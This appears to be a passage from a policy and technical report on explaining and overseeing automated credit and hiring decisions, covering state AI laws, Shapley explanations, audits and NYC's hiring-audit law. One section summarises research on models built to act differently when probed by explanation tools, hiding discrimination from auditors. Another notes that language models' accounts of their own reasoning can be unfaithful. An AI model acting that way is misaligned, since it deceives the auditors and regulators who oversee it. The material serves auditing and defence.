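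The Chamber also wants companies to disclose categories of data sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", rather than name particular sources. Tracing each figure to its origin could be expensive for a lender with many vendors. But the applicant cannot correct the $640 debt unless she knows which bureau reported it. Federal law already requires a lender to name the bureau, so the draft would matter most to people refused a job or a flat because of other data.

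The Chamber also objects that disclosing scores could help people work out how a model operates and exploit it. That seems more plausible for a fraud score than for one applicant's predicted risk of default, and the statute already protects fraud prevention.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called it a positive step but testified at the October hearing that many of its provisions would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

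A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, which had not yet taken effect. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the disclosure duties compelled speech and that the discrimination provisions forced companies to take race and sex into account, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. A magistrate judge then approved a joint request to suspend enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. The wording quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine extends this protection to any replacement law passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189.

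Accounts differ on when xAI had to file that motion. Davis Wright Tremaine counts 28 days from the new legislation, giving a deadline of 11 June, while McDermott counts from the final regulations. HR Dive reports that the period could begin with either. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended in October, and no ruling on an injunction appears to have followed by early December. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, since the legislature removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

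If the order still stands on 5 January, the state could not penalise the lender for failing to send the applicant her Colorado notice. The lender should prepare the notice anyway, because the suspension could end within two weeks of a ruling. The federal duties don't depend on the case.

### California's opt-out or appeal

California's privacy regulations are narrower than Colorado's law, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's law has no size limit and includes nonprofits. California also leaves out insurance and public benefits. Its rules cover a significant decision only if the system makes it without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information,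 and have authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply when a loan underwriter just clicks "confirm" on every refusal.

Before a covered business uses the system, it must tell people how the system works, what role any human has and what happens to those who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. The business must also offer either an opt-out, with the decision made another way, or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception covers some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a candidate's ability to perform, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

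A borrower who is refused a loan will probably get little from these rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that covers most of the data in a loan application. The rules matter more to someone rejected by an employer's software. The regulations don't mention correction in the process for automated decisions, though Californians have a separate general right to correct their personal data. Colorado's privacy law also lets people opt out of some automated profiling, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new statute doesn't settle how the two laws interact.

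### What makes human review meaningful

These laws rely on human review more than any other remedy, but it is easy to provide in name only. Colorado's definition, the strictest of them, requires a reviewer who is trained, has authority to change the decision, and has enough information to understand the model's limits and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the model's output.

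In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

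Reviewers do not always defer to the score, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault made the system display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. Neither study concerns lending, and the two settings differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that reviewers do better when they have their own evidence to check the score against.

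An underwriter who sees only the 212 inputs and the predicted risk of 11.3 percent will find that the risk is above the limit and uphold the refusal. To catch the error, the underwriter needs the applicant's letter, the lender's copy of her credit file and perhaps a statement from the company owed the $640. The lender can also hide the score until the underwriter has recorded an initial view. A second underwriter should handle the review, since the first has already upheld the refusal.

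If one in ten of the 4,000 people refused each month asked for this kind of review, and each review took an hour, the lender would need two or three full-time reviewers. A lender that makes $60 million of new loans a month would struggle to persuade a regulator that this is not "commercially reasonable".

The share of refusals that reviewers overturn is a useful warning sign but hard to interpret alone. If they overturn none of 400 refusals, either the model made no mistakes or nobody looked properly. The lender can find out which by slipping in 20 old applications with known errors, such as a debt that belonged to somebody else, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

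## Producing accurate explanations

An adverse action notice has to name the factors that counted most against an applicant, so the lender needs a way to work out which ones those were. This is harder than it sounds, even with a scorecard, the oldest and simplest kind of credit model. A scorecard gives points for each characteristic, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70:

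| | Credit use | Length of history | Recent applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Maximum | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| Average approved applicant | 30 | 35 | 25 | 90 |
| Average applicant who only just passed | 28 | 17 | 25 | 70 |

Compared with the maximum points available, the applicant lost 40 points on credit use (the share of her credit limits that she has borrowed), 30 on length of history and 15 on recent applications, so the main reason is credit use. Compared with the average approved applicant, she scored 10, 25 and 10 points lower, so the main reason is length of history. Compared with people who only just passed, she scored 8, 7 and 10 points lower, so the main reason is recent applications. Her own points are the same in all three comparisons, but depending on which reason the lender gives her, she might pay off a card, wait a few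 years or stop applying for credit.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the set of values that a lender measures from. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations of Regulation B, describes two acceptable baselines: the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The maximum is a poor baseline because it favours the factor that carries the most points, so the lender would give credit use as a reason to nearly everyone.

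Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline applicant close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and applicants who narrowly passed show what would have been enough. Their case study is a method that Wells Fargo researchers described in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). In the bank's example, the model refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25 percent, but the baseline applicant has a risk of only 1.6 percent. The method would also work with a closer baseline.

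Comparing a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed still requires choosing which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they replaced 50 people chosen at random with the 50 the model treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32 percent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason 93 percent of the time.

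One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. When she was compared with the random group, her leading reason was the overdue account, because only about half of that group had ever paid late. When she was compared with the similar group, it was credit use, because everyone in that group had paid late but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

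No calculation can settle which group is right, so the model risk committee should decide. It should approve one baseline for all applicants, record it with the model version and treat any change to it as a change to the model. If staff could pick a baseline for each applicant, they could choose the one that gives the most convenient reason.

### Shapley values

A scorecard's points simply add up, but in the lender's credit model the effect of one input can depend on another. The usual way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game:

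*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. In words, staff switch the inputs from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, record how much the prediction changes when they switch input *i*, and average that change over every possible order.

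Take the applicant from January 2027, who has monthly debts of $1,890, two missed payments and a predicted risk of 11.3 percent. Suppose the baseline differs from her only in these two inputs:

| Monthly debts | Missed payments | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | None | 6.4% |
| $1,890 | None | 8.6% |
| $1,250 | Two | 7.9% |
| $1,890 | Two | 11.3% |

If staff switch debts first, debts add 2.2 points and missed payments then add 2.7. In the other order, missed payments add 1.5 points and debts then add 3.4. The averages are 2.8 points for debts and 2.1 for missed payments, which add up to the full gap of 4.9, so debts are the main reason. With a baseline of $1,600 in debts and a risk of 7.6 percent, the same method might give 1.25 points to debts and 2.45 to missed payments, which would make missed payments the main reason.

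Correlated inputs can also distort the ranking of inputs. Suppose the model also uses the ratio of debts to income and splits the weight on debt equally between the two debt inputs. Each then gets 1.4 points, and missed payments move to the top of the list with 2.1, although debts matter as much as before. The lender can avoid this by grouping related inputs and switching the whole group at once. Grouping also prevents impossible records, such as a low balance combined with a high share of the limit in use.

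Some versions of the method fill in the missing inputs from people with similar records instead of from a fixed baseline, so an input can get credit for what it has in common with other inputs. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt from their simulated risk formula, the debt's average share of the evidence about refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Crediting inputs this way may help an analyst studying what predicts default, but a US notice may name only factors that the model scored.

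With 212 inputs, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the software package SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from samples. If the lender sorts the inputs into 12 groups that match its reason codes (the standard phrases it uses in notices), each baseline applicant requires only 4,096 combinations. A computer can run them all, so the result has no sampling error.

An explanation can be calculated exactly and still be unhelpful. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short history and high credit use add 4 units to a risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 units and recent enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 units each to history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either history or credit use alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice.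 If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have led to approval. The lender finds it by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′) subject to the model approving *x*′

where *x* is the applicant's record, *x*′ a changed record and *c* the cost of getting from one to the other. If risk falls evenly as debts fall from $1,890 to $1,250, the applicant would pass at about $1,640. The lender could write: "We would have approved this loan if your monthly debts had been $250 lower."

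According to the table, she would also have passed with no missed payments, but she can't undo those. She can only wait until they are more than 12 months old. The search therefore needs rules about which changes are feasible. Age can only rise, past events can't be changed, and a lower debt figure must also lower the ratio of debts to income. The lender also has to decide how to compare a cut of $250 a month with a wait of several months. Which is easier depends on the applicant, so it is better to offer two or three options than to guess.

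### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reported that explanation methods often contradict one another. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had often encountered this in their jobs. The researchers then compared six methods in pairs. When explaining a neural network's predictions of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

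Some of the disagreement between feature attribution methods now looks like a misunderstanding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so they need not agree. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and have small sampling errors before concluding that they really disagree.

A single method can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, drawing a new background sample of 100 records each time. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading reason for a neural network's predictions differed in 43 percent of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32 percent. On two smaller datasets, the leading reason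 stayed the same in about 96 or 97 percent of runs. Reasons could change between runs even when the model was confident in its prediction.

Explanations that hardly change between runs can also be wrong. Hwang and colleagues produced such explanations by condensing the background data into a few typical records. But on the borrower data, 78 to 90 percent of them differed from explanations based on the full data by more than the researchers' benchmark for the top three inputs.

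Explanations can also vary with the choice of model. In 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with matching predictions could have different explanations, mainly when they belonged to different families. If the lender replaces a neural network with boosted trees, its notices may therefore give different reasons for the same decisions.

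### Explanations designed to deceive

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company could fool both SHAP and LIME. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to predictions near the applicant's record. Both methods query the model with artificial records that often look unlike real ones. The researchers built a model that discriminated against real people but gave harmless answers to records it recognised as artificial, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues later hid bias from SHAP by tampering with the choice of background records, so the baseline is also a security matter.

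Better software may not fix this weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that it affects any method that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs, because a company can present a different model from the one it uses. The paper recommends inspecting the model directly or using models that need no separate explanation.

A lender that builds its own model can calculate explanations from the archived model file whose hash is in the decision log. Its validators can also search the code for a second set of rules. If the lender uses a vendor's model that it can't inspect, validators can submit pairs of real applications that differ in only a few inputs and check whether the scores differ as the vendor's explanations imply.

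A company can also mislead by choosing which true explanation to give. For example, an applicant might have been approved with lower debts, a higher income or an older credit file, but the lender always mentions the option that raises the fewest questions about its model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about such selection. The lender can limit it by setting the rules for finding these options in advance and logging every option found.

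### Advice that changes nothing

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether the factors in a typical notice would help people get a loan. They used public credit data and named up to four factors for each refused person. In one test, on home equity loans with a logistic regression, 77 percent of SHAP explanations and 93 percent of LIME explanations named no factor that would have led to approval if the person had changed only that one.

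The poor results in that test were only partly due to the methods. No change would have let 22 percent of the refused people pass, and another 37 percent needed to change at least two things. A single change would have worked for the remaining 41 percent, and SHAP named a useful factor for just over half of them.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by the share of possible changes to each one that would lead to approval. If a person with three loans would be approved with two or none, but not with one, the number of loans scores two-thirds. Age scores zero because nobody can choose to change it.

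Their models did behave in this odd way. One person using 99 percent of her available credit would have passed at 66 percent but not at 55. Another would have passed only by earning at least $581 a month less. A notice that named only "credit use" would not have told the first person how far to reduce it, and one that named only "income" would probably have led the second to try to earn more. A lender that finds such a case should fix the model, for example by training it so that higher income can never raise predicted risk.

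Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people who have no way to pass, and alerting the developers or regulators. A US lender can't withhold it, because it must give its principal reasons whether or not they are any use to the applicant. It also can't replace a true reason with a more helpful one. The notice should therefore list the reasons for the refusal and, separately, any changes that would have led to approval.

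### Advice that a later update makes false

Suppose the applicant follows the advice for eight months, cuts her monthly debts to $1,640 and applies again in September 2027. By then the lender has replaced version 4.2 with version 4.3, which estimates her risk at 10.4 percent. The lender refuses her, although the advice was true when she received it.

Researchers have known for several years that retraining can have this effect. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) found that even advice designed to withstand changes can fail when the world changes. Competition can also make advice fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a scheme with limited places in which several people reach the score they were told to reach, this raises the threshold, and one of them is refused again. The same could happen at the lender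 if it approved the best 6,000 applicants each month instead of everyone below 10 percent.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours programmers with a lot of activity on GitHub. If the employer advises rejected candidates to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. The next version of the model then learns that activity no longer indicates skill, so the candidates who followed the advice do not benefit. Advice to get a relevant degree would probably continue to help, because studying makes people better programmers.

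In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 percent after the model was retrained. It did not fall when the advice was limited to changes that improved the outcome itself. The researchers deliberately made the superficial changes easier, and most of their other tests used invented data, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about lending. The distinction between the two kinds of advice still applies to loans. Paying off debt makes a borrower more likely to repay a new loan, while delaying an application until an old enquiry drops off the credit file may only improve the score.

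The lender can take several precautions:

- It can build in a margin. Advice aimed at a risk of 9 percent would tell the applicant to reduce her debts to about $1,455.
- It can put an expiry date on the advice, perhaps six months, and honour it until then even if the model changes. If 100 people returned with a risk of 10.4 percent, about 10 would default.
- Before each release, it can run all current advice through the new version. With 4,000 refusals a month, there would be about 24,000 sets of advice to check. If 1,200 no longer worked, the lender could write to those people before they acted on it.

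### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. An explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model and is wrong wherever the two differ. A readable model avoids this error because it serves as its own explanation.

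Rudin argues that the difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models is often small for tables of meaningful inputs, which is the kind of data lenders use. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition on home equity loans, her team's readable model also performed about as well as the leading opaque ones. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to readable models, and Krishna and colleagues say explanation methods attract interest because neural networks often beat simpler models.

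Neither example proves that every lender could switch without loss. A conventional scorecard gives each characteristic a fixed value. This approach fails when the effect of one input reverses depending on another. Sudjianto and Burakov built such an effect into their simulation. Where the age of the credit file clearly mattered, the conventional value pointed in the right direction in only 28 percent of cases. But they designed the effect to be difficult, and a readable model could include a separate rule for it.

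Critics can also point out that readability solves only part of the problem. The scorecard at the start of this section is as readable as a model can be, and it still produced three different main reasons. The logistic regression in Cheon and colleagues' test was also fairly simple, but most of the notices about it did not help. A regression with 212 inputs is not easy to read. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

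The lender can use its own data to measure what switching to a readable model would cost. Suppose its best readable model approves the same number of people as the complex one, but 4.1 percent of them default instead of 4.0 percent. That is 6 more defaults a month, which cost $30,000 if the lender loses $5,000 on each. The lender can compare this with what it spends on calculating, testing and defending explanations of the complex model. With a gap that small, the readable model seems the better choice. The developers should have to show that a complex model's benefits justify the extra work, because nobody can check the accuracy of its notices as directly as those of a readable model.

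### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own output in fluent prose. If an underwriter asks the lender's statement checker why it flagged an account, the checker will give a plausible answer, but that answer may not describe what produced the flag.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, so they contain real information. But even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

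*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady improvement beyond a modest size, but it used a different test.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of explanations do not suit language models, partly because both the answer and the explanation can vary between identical requests. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends Rudin's argument to language models. It argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so developers should build in readable components from the start.

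The lender can use a simple test from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The test adds one detail to a text and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that detail. For example, staff could add a payment to a betting company to each of 200 old bank statements. If the payment changes the result for 40 statements and the explanation mentions it for only 28 of them, the explanations leave out the deciding factor in 30 percent of those cases. Results also vary by chance, so staff should run each statement several times with and without the payment.

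On this evidence, a lender should not use a language model's account of its own reasoning as the reasons in a notice. It is safer for the lender to calculate the reasons first and then have the model put them into plain words. A program can then check that the notice gives the same factors and figures as the calculation.

### An acceptance test for explanations

Before the lender approves a version of the credit model, validators can test its explanations on 500 refused applications. The pass marks below are illustrative.

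| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Give the named factors the baseline's values and rescore | Risk falls at least 90% as far as with the best alternative set of the same size, in 95% of cases |
| Stability | Repeat the calculation ten times with new samples | Same leading reason in 99% of repeats |
| Comprehension | Show notices to 50 people who resemble applicants | 80% can say what counted against the applicant and what to check |
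| Advice | Make the recommended change in the saved inputs and rescore | Approval in every case |

The validators have to define fidelity before they measure it, because different tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model adds the same 6 percentage points of risk whether an applicant has a bankruptcy, a recent default or both. An applicant with both has a risk of 13 percent instead of 7, but the notice lists only the bankruptcy. A common test called comprehensiveness removes the listed factor and checks whether the risk falls sharply. The risk stays at 13 percent because of the default, so the notice fails. Another test, sufficiency, keeps only the listed factor and checks whether the risk stays high. The risk is still 13 percent, so the notice passes. Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts arise because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about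 the model.

The fidelity test in the table checks whether the lender named the factors that did most to keep the applicant from passing. With 12 groups of inputs and four reasons, there are only 495 possible sets to compare. The test would catch the error in Shanklin and colleagues' earlier example, because replacing late payments and enquiries removes 5.5 units, compared with 7 for late payments and credit use.

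If the lender calculates Shapley values exactly from a fixed baseline, the stability test should be easy to pass, so the validators should also retrain the model with different random starting points, as *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) did with 100 credit card default models. If two reasons keep switching order, the notice can list both without implying that one matters more.

The comprehension test needs people from outside the lender. The CFPB accepts a reason as brief as "length of residence", from which the reader can't tell whether the period was too short. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant had a credit account more than 24 years old, yet the age of her file counted against her in one of the comparisons. Anyone who read "length of credit history" in a notice would assume hers was too short. A sample of 50 gives only a rough answer, since a result of 80 percent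 is consistent with a true figure between about 67 and 89 percent.

Rescoring can show that the advice works in the model, but not that people can follow it. For each applicant who returns, the lender should therefore record what the earlier notice advised, what the applicant changed and which model version scored them. If many applicants made the recommended change and the lender still refused them, the advice is failing, even if it passed the acceptance test.

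## How organisations apply these controls in practice

The acceptance test for explanations is useful only if somebody runs it and somebody else can block the release when the model fails. Surveys record what organisations say about such arrangements and audits check what they did, but neither shows whether the people affected by the models are better off.

### Who does what

Many banks describe their arrangement as three lines of defence. The people who build and use a model come first, independent reviewers second and internal audit third. A committee decides on high-risk uses. At the lender, the roles look like this:

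| Role | Who has it | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Head of consumer lending | Is the model doing its job, and who acts if it isn't? |
| Independent reviewers | Validation team | Is the model sound and fit for this use? |
| Committee | Model risk committee | Will the lender accept the remaining risk? |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Did the others do what the policy requires? |

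Internal auditors check how validation was carried out and followed up, without repeating the tests. If the validators report that they back-tested a credit model on 6,000 loans, the auditor asks for the files, checks that the test came before the approval, and finds out whether anyone fixed the problems they found. The auditor can also go through a year of software invoices to look for products that contain a model and are missing from the inventory.

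A committee that meets for two hours a month and spends 40 minutes on each case can decide 36 cases a year. A bank with 300 models that each change twice a year has 600 decisions to make, so owners and individual reviewers have to handle most of them.

Organisations also have to choose between central and divisional control. A central team applies one standard but may not know how collections agents use a score. Reviewers inside the collections department know this, but they may report to the manager whose model they are reviewing. Jönsson and colleagues saw a related tension in their workshops with Swedish organisations. Organisations that built one application at a time often got quick results but ended up with fragmented tools and practices. Some highly centralised ones invested heavily in shared frameworks and governance but had too few working applications to benefit from them. Those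 that matured successfully alternated between the two approaches. The researchers' framework combines many organisations' experience, so it doesn't show how well any one of them did.

A reasonable compromise for the lender is a central inventory and validation team, with an owner in each department that uses a model.

Either arrangement can fail if nobody checks that the work is happening. Massachusetts alleged that the compliance officer at Earnest, a student loan company, had never received a fair lending certificate. If so, an internal auditor could have found this out by asking to see the latest one.

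New York State's agencies oversaw their own use of AI without central control. The state comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined the agencies for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport, where uses of AI included monitoring prisoners, detecting licence fraud and assisting older people. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that each agency had its own approach to oversight, and that the comptroller found no inventory of AI systems, limited training and inadequate safeguards. BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, so it has an interest in publicising such findings, but the findings are the comptroller's.

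A later state audit covered New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. According to City & State (2026), the city's technology office responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A record could mean better reporting, more tools or both, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing. An auditor could estimate that by checking purchases against the list. If the auditor traces 50 invoices to 50 different tools and finds only 35 of them on the list, about 30 percent of purchased tools are probably missing.

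### What UK financial firms say they do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about AI agents.

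Of those 105 firms, 94 percent said they had firmwide AI "policies, principles or standards". Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing. At least roughly 45 firms therefore reported having a policy but no ongoing monitoring.

Even these figures may be too high. A firm with a single page of principles can truthfully claim to have them, and a firm that monitors one system out of thirty might report that it monitors its systems. Firms also chose whether to take part. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a law firm's notice, encouraged all firms to respond by 31 July, but those with controls to report probably had more reason to do so. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only.

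The survey found that 86 percent of firms used AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022. The regulators warn against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and scope changed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents.

Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84 percent of firms in that earlier survey had an accountable person for AI and 72 percent named executives. But an executive can explain little about a system that nobody at the firm understands. In 2026, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all reported AI systems and 53 percent of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that only 24 percent of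 firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

Supervisors have seen similar problems. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contact with firms and testing programmes. A press alert reproduced by Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. These examples are consistent with the firms' own answers, but because a supervisor chose them, they can't show how common the problems are.

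### Local Law 144 and the employers that posted nothing

New York City has tried to make outside review compulsory. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths screen. The law does not prohibit employers from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, but doing so may violate laws against discrimination.

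*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

The other 95 percent may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. If an employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and two interviews 30 percent each, the law applies. If another employer using the same software gives the score 30 percent and one interview 40 percent, the law probably doesn't apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights.

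Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer uses no covered tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but decided that publishing was too risky.
- It sent candidates the notice by email or post.
- It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

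Some of the missing postings are breaches and others aren't. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. The 18 postings would mean 6 percent compliance if 300 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 90 percent if only 20 did. Employers don't have to publish anything that would show which figure is closer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store CVs, so this comparison doesn't prove a breach either.

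### What the published audits leave out

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits in their larger sample. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. The high ratios may also reflect which employers published, since an employer with poor results could decide that the law didn't cover its tool and so not publish.

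Missing data make the ratios hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate. If *n* is the number of known applicants in the group, *s* the number selected and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, then

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

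Suppose an employer selects 180 of the 400 applicants known to belong to group B, or 45 percent, and 50 percent of group A. The published ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their group. If all 200 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 30 percent and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all instead, the group's rate would be 63 percent.

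Under that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent. Many of the published ratios are therefore not enough to rule out discrimination, though these calculations don't show that any tool discriminates.

Some audits had little to do with how employers used the tools. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates, and at least one audit generated the candidates' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually come out about equal for every group, however the real tool behaves. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on one vendor's tools that probably shared some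 of the same analyses.

Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the tool was first used in 86 percent of the audits, although the law requires it. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the applicants were different or because the vendor had changed the tool. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

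Even a complete and accurate audit of final results could miss unequal treatment. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of registered job seekers and 49.8 percent of those hired, with no statistically significant gap. Following candidates through the whole process revealed five disparities. For example, the ratio between the sexes in shortlisting was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. Pay gaps remained within 15 of 20 sectors. Employers checking whether their hiring is fair should therefore test each stage separately, even if the law requires less.

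### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement that called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, but the hotline's failures make this weak evidence that candidates had none.

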